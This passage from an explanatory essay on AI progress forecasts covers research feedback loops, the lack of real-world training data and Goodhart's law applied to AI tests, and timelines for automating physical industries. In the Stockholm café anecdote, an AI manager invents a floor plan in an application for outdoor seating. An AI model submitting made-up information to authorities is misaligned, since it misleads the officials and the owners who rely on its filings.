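If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over four months with r = 1.5 and almost three years with r = 0.75, if the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson estimate that language model efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that r is above 1.

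They discuss two main obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run, and training each new model can take months. They think more efficient algorithms could partly solve both problems, because experiments and training runs would need less compute. Wiblin is less sure. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet such gains have only kept progress roughly constant. He thinks full automation might only double the pace of progress, or might multiply it by 10 or 20. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training runs, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely in its model.

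Eth and Davidson start from systems that can do every task in AI research, so they assume that AI can already handle that field's rare problems. They also estimate progress from gains in efficiency, measured as the drop in computing power needed for the same performance, for example at recognising images or playing Go. A system can become more efficient at what it already does without learning to solve rarer problems. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that new capabilities are much harder to measure, and think these may have mattered more than efficiency.

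The theory of separate skills gives a rough idea of how much greater efficiency could help. With a power of −1.5, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power would let a model learn skills about 63 times rarer. But the model would need about 63 times as much data, and the data would have to include those skills.

### Do systems have to meet problems in the world?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this data doesn't exist for most work. Books and websites contain plenty of advice about negotiating, raising money or winning elections, but no full record of people doing these things step by step. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. Reed compares training on advice to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A system that learns a thousand times more from each example still gains nothing if there are no relevant examples.

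Reed thinks simulating the missing experience wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers inside a data centre can't tell whether a simulation is right. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts, such as whether customers will buy a new product. An AI company that relied on its own tests would therefore produce systems that did very well on those tests but were disappointing elsewhere. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

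Reed concludes that AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, slowly and in the real economy. He admits that parts of this are guesswork, and he relies heavily on the claim that training on one task does little for others. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against the strongest version of that claim. People also handle many situations they have never practised, as careful drivers do. Reed replies that developers can't design a system that learns well from any experience unless they have varied, real problems to test it on. Wiblin says one of the biggest open questions in forecasting is how much training on easily checked tasks helps with other work, and he thinks AI companies may know more about this than they publish.

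Time may be harder to overcome than a lack of data. Many copies of a system can find rare examples quickly, but they can't make the consequences arrive sooner. If an unpaid supplier takes six weeks to complain, ten rounds of trying a new approach and learning from the result take more than a year, however many copies are running. Wide deployment could remove most of the delay in learning for problems with quick feedback, but it would remove much less for a drug trial or a long lawsuit.

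Early attempts to put AI in charge of whole businesses show how much there is to learn. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs handed over to an AI manager. The manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, which systems a few years earlier could not have done. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and invented a floor plan for its application for outdoor seating. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A person would have noticed most of these mistakes within days, so deployment can supply this kind of experience fairly fast. Wiblin adds that no existing test can show whether AI is improving more slowly on such messy work than on tidy tasks.

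Forecasters who expect automated research soon still allow some years for the physical economy. Greenblatt's median for parity in manufacturing, mining, construction, other industries and war is late 2034, nearly four years after his median for AI research. He reports that Cotra's medians are early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for production. Greenblatt explains that the difference between two medians overstates the typical wait, because each step has a small chance of taking very long. For example, his median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work is about three and a half years after his median for research parity, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the wait to be about 1.75 years.
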